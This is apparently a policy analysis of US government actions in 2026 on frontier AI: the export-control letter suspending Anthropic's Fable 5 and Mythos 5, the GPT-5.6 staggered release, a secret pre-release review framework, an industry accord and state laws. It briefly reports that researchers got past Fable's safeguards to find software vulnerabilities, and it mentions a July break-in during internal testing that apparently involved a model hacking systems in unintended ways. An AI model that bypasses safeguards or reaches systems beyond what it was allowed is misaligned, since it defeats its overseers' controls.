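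Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. BIS had used the same kind of notice to stop sales of Nvidia's H20. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a foreign national anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. But he gave no basis for thinking the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

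The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks presented the licence requirement as a reluctant last resort.

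Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the same finding narrow. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known and ones other public models could also find. It is unclear how long Anthropic had to respond before the letter arrived. Reuters' source said the administration approached the company the same Friday. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours.

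### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter did not bar Americans in the United States from using Fable, but Anthropic disabled the model for them too because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking internet addresses outside the country would not have been enough. A passport check would have misclassified permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, who do not count as foreign for this purpose, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Anthropic would therefore have needed each user's immigration status, which an AI company ordinarily has no reason to collect.

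Business customers were harder still. Many of them connect their own software to Anthropic's models, so Anthropic receives requests from a company's program without knowing which employee is behind them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that the rule could cover internal tools, automated agents and any other system that passed requests to the models. Suppose that one worker in 20 is a foreign national under the rule. The chance that a customer with 50 employees has none is

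0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent

Anthropic therefore could not have assumed that it was safe to serve even a small American company. With a few weeks' notice, it might have asked customers to certify who would use the models.

The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A lasting rule like this would make it hard for American AI companies to employ foreign researchers, because those researchers could not work on the newest models without a licence.

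### The terms of restoration

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the requirement for Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The less protected model returned first because the government knew who would be using it.

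On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models.

| From | Who could use the models without a licence | Customers who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone Anthropic accepted | The public for Fable, selected partners for Mythos |
| 12 June | Americans and permanent residents in the US | None |
| 26 June | For Mythos, also the listed organisations and their foreign staff | The listed organisations, for Mythos only |
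| 1 July | Anyone Anthropic accepted | The public for Fable, a set of US organisations for Mythos |

In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models and work with the government on how to release future ones. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports these terms and adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or if circumstances changed. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) similarly reports that Lutnick cited a pledge to work on "protocols and standards" for later models.

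In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises in return to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help government testers and computing power for government research. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refused harmless coding requests more often.

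Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as inadequate. The two judgements could both be reasonable, since strong safeguards may still have a serious gap, but the department has not publicly explained how they fit together.

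Lutnick wrote on social media that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. His phrase describes a release approval more than an export decision. The department had no published criteria for such an approval. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked what criteria would end the restriction, who would decide and whether other companies' models had faced the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

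### Does answering a prompt export a model?

BIS's regulations cover physical goods, software and technology. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export in two main ways. The first is sending an item out of the United States, physically or electronically. The second is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the regulations call a *deemed export*. An American engineer who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in California has, for legal purposes, exported it to China.

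A deemed export therefore requires a *release*. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.15, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with them orally or in writing.

When someone sends Fable a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer. The user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not release it, because nothing has been revealed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as not an export in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

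The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly have been needed if BIS already had authority over remote access.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that the controlled item is the model's answer rather than the model. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Some equipment and software for cyberattacks are controlled, so an answer that helped someone build them might count as technology, and Anthropic plainly releases its models' answers to users. But this theory would cover only dangerous answers, and most people ask for help with ordinary work. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, a factual question on which the two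 sides disagreed. The Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models, not any particular kind of answer.

The government's position is strongest on the weights, which are the technology itself. A control on the weights would not have affected ordinary users, because they stay on Anthropic's servers, but it could have stopped foreign employees from working with the weights. These employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

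Anthropic had a possible defence in section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software. The Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible, since Fable was already widely available. However, it is hard to reconcile with the argument that using a model over the internet gives the user none of its technology, because opening the model to the public would then not publish that technology either. The defence works better if the government defeats that argument, because Anthropic would then have released the same technology to the public for three days. It could not have helped with Mythos 5, which only a few organisations had received.

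### The powers the letter cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision. The same section requires the department to consult other agencies and notify the public before it identifies such a technology, and the four House members asked whether it had done so.

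The other was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported abilities gave this finding some factual basis, but knew of no earlier case in which BIS had used such grounds to restrict every foreign person. The risk of diversion to military intelligence in those countries does not obviously justify requiring a licence for people elsewhere, such as a programmer in Canada.

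The government could answer that a narrower rule would not have worked. Anyone can reach an online model through a company or an internet address in another country, and Anthropic had said it could not tell its users' nationalities. A rule limited to Russian users, for example, might therefore have protected very little. This is a practical defence of the letter's breadth, but it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

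The department had weaker alternatives. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS had declined to enforce, contained a category for the weights of advanced models. Reviving part of the rule would have embarrassed an administration that had condemned it, and a control on weights would not have applied to people who only used the model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category meant for newly important items, so that every developer would at least know which models were covered.

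The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, and it has used them against Russia. But these powers come from a separate emergency-powers statute, which bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and those might well include a model's answers.

On this evidence, the letter's authority over ordinary users looks doubtful. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, before the legal basis was public. His support also depended on the order's scope, and was strongest for control of model weights and weakest for control of the use of a running model.

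### The case for acting quickly

Distillation is the government's best argument that using a model can amount to a transfer. A rival developer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gains some of the original model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models.

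A comparison with existing export rules does not help the government's case. The regulations exclude *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the human-readable source code. Distillation also requires asking a model so many questions that the government could have targeted heavy, automated use without restricting most foreign customers.

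Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions reporting that the government acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim rests on one source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

Hoefer explains that officials might control any model with a sensitive ability, without waiting for proof that it adds to what adversaries can already do, because the government cannot take a capability back once an adversary has it. Anthropic argued instead that only the additional danger should matter. In its tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had in Amazon's report. If the tests are right, denying foreigners access to Fable kept little of what that report described from Chinese intelligence, though a later way round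 the safeguards might have revealed more.

The way the dispute ended suggests that officials cared more about safeguards than about capability. The government let Fable return after Anthropic improved the filter and made its promises, although the underlying model was just as capable on 1 July as on 12 June. Sacks had said from the start that the administration hoped for this outcome "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026).

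### Objections to the letter

Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. More than 100 researchers later objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. People who protect hospitals or banks use these models to find flaws before criminals do. CEPA wrote afterwards that the shutdown had hurt defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so any lasting shift of customers to Chinese models would be hard to trace to it. The greater risk is that foreign buyers who expect further interruptions will pay for a worse model that Washington cannot switch off, as CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes.

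Some critics suspected that the suspension was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the Commerce Department's letter as proof that he had been right to cut the company off. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable abilities. But the government negotiated with Anthropic from the first weekend and lifted the restriction in 18 days, and OpenAI came under pressure to limit its GPT-5.6 model in the same month. The earlier dispute may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but there is little evidence that retaliation was their main motive.

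Supporters of AI regulation also disliked the letter. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of earlier attempts at AI oversight, calls export control the "fastest and least answerable" instrument available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* observes that an administration unwilling to regulate AI more broadly may have no other instrument to use. Without a statute that lets someone stop a dangerous release, officials who fear one will look for an existing law that might let them stop it.

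Anthropic wanted such a statute. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts, and that this letter did not meet that standard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed much the same thing days earlier, with outside testing and protection against political favouritism.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

The only known court challenge to the letter came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek a temporary order blocking its enforcement in the meantime.

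Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also invoked the protection for informational materials. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that he feared the government could do the same to OpenAI or any other company, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

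Anthropic did not join the case. It was already fighting the government over the Pentagon's blacklist, and a second lawsuit might have slowed the talks that restored its models. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims in early July, days after the government lifted the restriction (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court decided whether answering a prompt is an export. The department could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and a judge might again have no time to rule if the department again lifted the restriction within three weeks.

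### A disclaimer about one power, a licence under another

The executive order and the letter are legally compatible, even though the government disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June and required a licence on 12 June. Section 3(c) of the order limits how officials may read section 3, but it does not forbid licensing under other laws, which section 5 expressly keeps in force. If the letter was unlawful, it was because of the export statute and regulations, not the order.

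The Brennan Center complains that the Commerce Department exceeded the consultative role that Trump's order gave it. However, that role concerned the new testing process, and the department was using a separate power. Trump could have ruled out compulsory approval altogether by telling every department not to use its existing powers to require it, but his order did not do so.

The two measures did conflict in purpose. Section 3 was meant to persuade developers to bring their models to the government voluntarily, and it assured them that this would not become a licensing system. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before release, but still lost the use of the model three days after launch. Another developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating would not protect it. It could also conclude that refusing to cooperate was now riskier, because officials who first heard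 of a danger after launch might use the same power.

Anthropic's promises of 30 June largely matched the voluntary framework, including early access for government testers. Under section 3, a developer could decline to take part without penalty. Anthropic could still decline, but the Commerce Department had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

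## GPT-5.6 and the unpublished US review of new models

OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. The US government had asked for this staggered release two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. In August the White House finished a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but did not publish it. Officials describe the process as voluntary, while critics call it licensing in practice.

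### The GPT-5.6 release

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and what the models could do. It said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of "trusted partners" and had told the government who they were. It objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying that it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media the same day that the company had been planning an open launch.

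Press reports give the government a larger role. Altman told staff in a memo on 25 June that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. OpenAI's public wording could mean only that it sent officials a list, but the memo implies that officials could reject a customer. Quartz (2026) cites Bloomberg for the figure of 20 partners, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name them.

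The request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then spoke to Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick warned the company not to proceed without approval from more agencies. Indian manufacturers faced a similar problem when they had an industrial licence but no foreign currency.

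A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests partly support this. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model exploits software flaws, the largest version, Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. But Sol did not independently build a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers, and OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level on its own scale of cyber risk. OpenAI also cited its uncertainty about misuse as a reason for a phased release, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that the company had planned an open one.

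CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly two days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also quotes a White House official denying this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

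Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI did not need a licence, because it could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But if the press reports are right, it waited for the government's consent, which makes the review an informal release approval.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

CAISI was already testing unreleased models under agreements with their developers. On 5 May it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The earlier agreements, from 2024, were with OpenAI and Anthropic. By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

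Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what the model could do if users later found a way round the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings.

The announcement describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements, and does not mention any power to stop a release. CAISI has no permanent basis in law (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*), so the Commerce Secretary can change its role without Congress.

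Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. Seven weeks later, OpenAI was negotiating its release with two White House offices and Lutnick, while CAISI did the testing. A developer could therefore have followed the agreements exactly without knowing whose consent it needed.

### The unpublished framework

Trump's June order had called for a more settled process by 1 August. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NSA's director decides which models it covers, in consultation with other officials. The threshold and the tests behind it are classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

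A developer can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, but it has to ask the government whether the model will exceed a secret capability threshold. Secrecy has an advantage, because a company that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much less dangerous.

The order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework for giving the government access to models. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete but would stay private, because being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).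 Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticised the H200 approvals, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

People briefed at those meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. During a review of up to 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, with no single office in charge.

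Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what users will get. But if testers find a serious problem at that stage, the company has little time to fix it before the planned launch, so a thorough review is more likely to delay the release.

### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open models, and it reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Review before release matters most for these models because a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them. Anthropic could switch Fable off three days after launch because the weights were on its own servers.

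One reason for the exclusion is that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, saying that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A voluntary American review cannot bind Moonshot or Alibaba, the Chinese companies that develop those models. If the review covered open models, it would delay participating American developers but not their Chinese competitors.

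The exclusion still gives Chinese developers some advantage over American companies with closed models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration worried more about a few closed American companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition. The government has considered other controls on Chinese models, such as putting their developers on the Entity List. Such controls would limit who could use the models in the United States, but not what the models could do elsewhere.

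### What happened to later models

Public information about the models released after GPT-5.6 is thin.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Known contact with the government | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, limited; 9 July, public | Requested limits, CAISI tests | 13 days |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | July | Access before release | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Anthropic worked "very closely" with the White House on its releases | Not disclosed |
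| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, limited at first | Reviewed before release | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | 9 November | No review confirmed | Not disclosed |

Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, gave this description of the company's work in FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Anthropic had promised in June to give officials earlier access to important models, so officials probably examined both later versions of Fable. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

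Astra is the best-documented case under the finished framework. Altman confirmed the review to Axios, called it productive, and said of the voluntary process, "we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released at launch, classes Astra as the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

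Astra therefore appeared more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's own measure. OpenAI first offered it only to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). There is no report that the government asked for this limit. OpenAI may have thought the limit sensible, or it may have expected a request and acted first. As developers learn what officials want, officials will need to make fewer explicit requests, and the government's influence will be harder to see.

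By early December 2026 there was still no sign of a published framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, including Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump in September to release the framework. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the framework still unpublished on 13 October. One unanswered question was whether it prevents American companies from sharing models with other governments.

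### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement on safety. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Each agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on its models during training and use;
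- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator to check them independently;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

Trump called these commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord appears to have no legal force, but its signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law (wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

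The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials and the six companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) includes the dates.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
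| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The government's review examines a particular model shortly before release, mainly for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, while the Accord covers a company's procedures throughout training and use. A review just before launch could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in in July, because it happened during internal testing, but better monitoring might have. The companies' promise to stop models from hacking systems "in unintended ways" closely addresses this gap in the review, so the break-in probably influenced the Accord.

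The auditor checks that the company's controls work as intended, while government testers assess how much damage the model could do. A company could therefore pass the audit and still have a model that worries the NSA. The auditor and the testers could also miss the same danger if the auditor relied on CAISI's tests, or if both relied on the company's own results.

The Accord's signatories also differ from the companies with CAISI agreements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

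Nobody has explained how the government would enforce the Accord. In October, Trump created a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, but gave it no stated role in enforcement, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, suggested that auditors could report to company boards, with officials still able to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its recommendations are therefore due around 12 February 2027.

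### Is this licensing in practice?

*What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), was already calling the system de facto licensing on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. It complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that the Anthropic letter, the GPT-5.6 request and the secret framework together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step does.

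A voluntary review works much like a licence if a company faces consequences for refusing, officials can delay the release, and the company cannot appeal.

The evidence on whether refusing a review harms a developer is mixed. No developer is known to have refused one and suffered for it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable, and its trouble began only after launch. But other developers saw the Commerce Department take Fable off the market within days, which the Center for American Progress calls an implicit threat. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, but OpenAI agreed to the request while Fable was still offline. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

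The threat does not have to be very likely to work. Suppose a company can either accept a 13-day delay, like OpenAI's, or refuse and risk an 18-day shutdown, like Anthropic's. If every lost day costs the same, refusing is the better choice unless the chance of a shutdown exceeds

13 / 18 ≈ 72 per cent

But a shutdown is worse than a delay, because customers have already begun to rely on the model. If each day of shutdown costs twice as much, the figure falls to

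13 / (2 × 18) ≈ 36 per cent

And if the company can fit most of the review into its own testing, so that it loses only two days, the figure falls to

2 / (2 × 18) ≈ 6 per cent

Companies can be made to accept a short delay with a smaller threat than a long delay would require. Short reviews are therefore not evidence that participation is voluntary, though they do make it much less burdensome.

The record is clearer on the government's power to delay a release. The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the public waited 13 days for it. The White House can fairly say OpenAI made the decision, but OpenAI said publicly it was acting on a request it disliked. It is unclear what happens if officials still have concerns after 30 days. The executive order gives them no power to extend a review, but it leaves the Commerce Department free to send another is-informed letter.

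OpenAI also had no known way to appeal. When an agency refuses a formal licence, the applicant can dispute the decision. Here the government made a request, OpenAI agreed, and neither published the reasons. Legion LegalTech could at least sue over the letter to Anthropic, but an OpenAI customer left out of the preview would have had little to challenge, because the government had not ordered anything. The unpublished framework might include an internal appeal, but an outsider could not rely on it.

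GPT-5.6 therefore faced most of the practical effects of a licensing requirement for two weeks. The evidence for a continuing licensing system is weaker. Astra's review is the only confirmed review of a model of similar or greater capability under the completed framework, and nobody has said that it delayed the launch.

### The case for an informal review

Supporters of the process argue that the government needs to see powerful models early and that formal regulation would be slower. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the executive order's "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in its analysis *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

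The record so far supports them on speed. OpenAI waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, while a Chinese developer usually waits several months for a filing number. Officials had no framework to follow in June and were dealing with a model that might soon help criminals attack hospitals or banks. A process that required public consultation before each decision could easily have been too slow to address that danger. The preview also gave some organisations two weeks to find flaws in their own software before potential attackers could use the same model.

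Some of the secrecy is also justified. A review may uncover unpatched software flaws or a reliable way around a model's safeguards, and publishing either would help attackers. By December, AI companies were finding weaknesses in cryptography serious enough for the task force to discuss, although the White House said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The government could publish who decides, how long a review takes, how it selects trusted partners and how a company can object, without revealing any test question or software flaw. Secrecy also makes a review much less useful to customers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that customers will not know which tests the review used, what counted as a pass or how a model compared with others.

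### Who chooses the trusted partners?

The executive order lets developers and officials choose early users together. For GPT-5.6, it seems that OpenAI proposed customers and the government approved them one by one. The finished framework was supposed to specify which partners would get early access, but Axios reported in August that this was still unclear, including whether foreign governments could qualify.

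A few weeks of early access to a new model can be valuable. A bank can repair its systems sooner than its competitors, and a software company can build products that others cannot yet offer. These advantages are a small economic rent created by the limit on access, and officials who choose partners customer by customer, without published criteria, decide who receives it. They may have had good reasons for picking each of the 20 organisations, but while the organisations remain unnamed, outsiders cannot check whether the list favoured critical infrastructure or companies with good connections.

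The Center for American Progress worries that the government could show political favouritism, for example by giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public rules would do little to prevent or reveal it.

### Companies in dispute with the government

Anthropic's experience is the best available guide to how the government might treat a company it has quarrelled with. The company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use also affected CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had given up his shares in the company to run the centre, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

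CAISI's tests are the most technical part of the review and the easiest to defend as neutral. But if officials can remove CAISI's director for having worked at a company they dislike, other developers may doubt that its results are independent.

During the talks over Fable, Anthropic changed its lead negotiator from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to another co-founder, Tom Brown. AI Central's *Reauthorized* says several reports credited the change with turning a political confrontation into a technical review, and adds that Amodei had angered the administration with his views on safety and his support for Kamala Harris in 2024. Anthropic was building a better filter during the same two weeks, so the change of negotiator may have mattered less than those reports suggest. Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* reports that Trump, who had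 once called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", later said Amodei had "responded very responsibly".

The dispute with the Pentagon did not keep Anthropic's later models off the market. The company released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and soon offered it to federal agencies. Two days after the release, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos. A company in Anthropic's position can therefore expect different treatment from different departments, and a ban by one need not stop another from buying its products. It would have no published standard for judging whether a delay was due to its model or its politics.

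## State laws and bills in Congress for a statutory approval system

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Unlike the White House framework, these laws set out developers' duties in public, but none of them lets the state stop a release. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government that power, but none had passed by early December 2026.

### What the three states require

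California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all place their heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found much the same requirement in the California and New York bills and a similar Michigan bill. The bills would require developers to explain how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models.

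California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and fines them up to $1 million per violation. New York gives them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois requires the same transparency and adds independent audits, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits check whether a company follows its own safety policies, so a company with weak policies could pass. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, which suggests they did not expect it to be much of a burden.

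Suppose that at 9 am on Monday 1 February 2027 a developer discovers that it has lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result. Its deadlines are:

New York: 72 hours, or 9 am on Thursday 4 February

California: 15 days, or Tuesday 16 February

The two laws duplicate each other but do not conflict, because neither forbids reporting early. The developer can satisfy both by sending both states, by Thursday morning, one report that contains everything either law requires. It will know less on Thursday than it would two weeks later, so it may have to send a correction. If the incident still threatens someone's life, California also sets an earlier deadline, requiring the developer to alert the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours.

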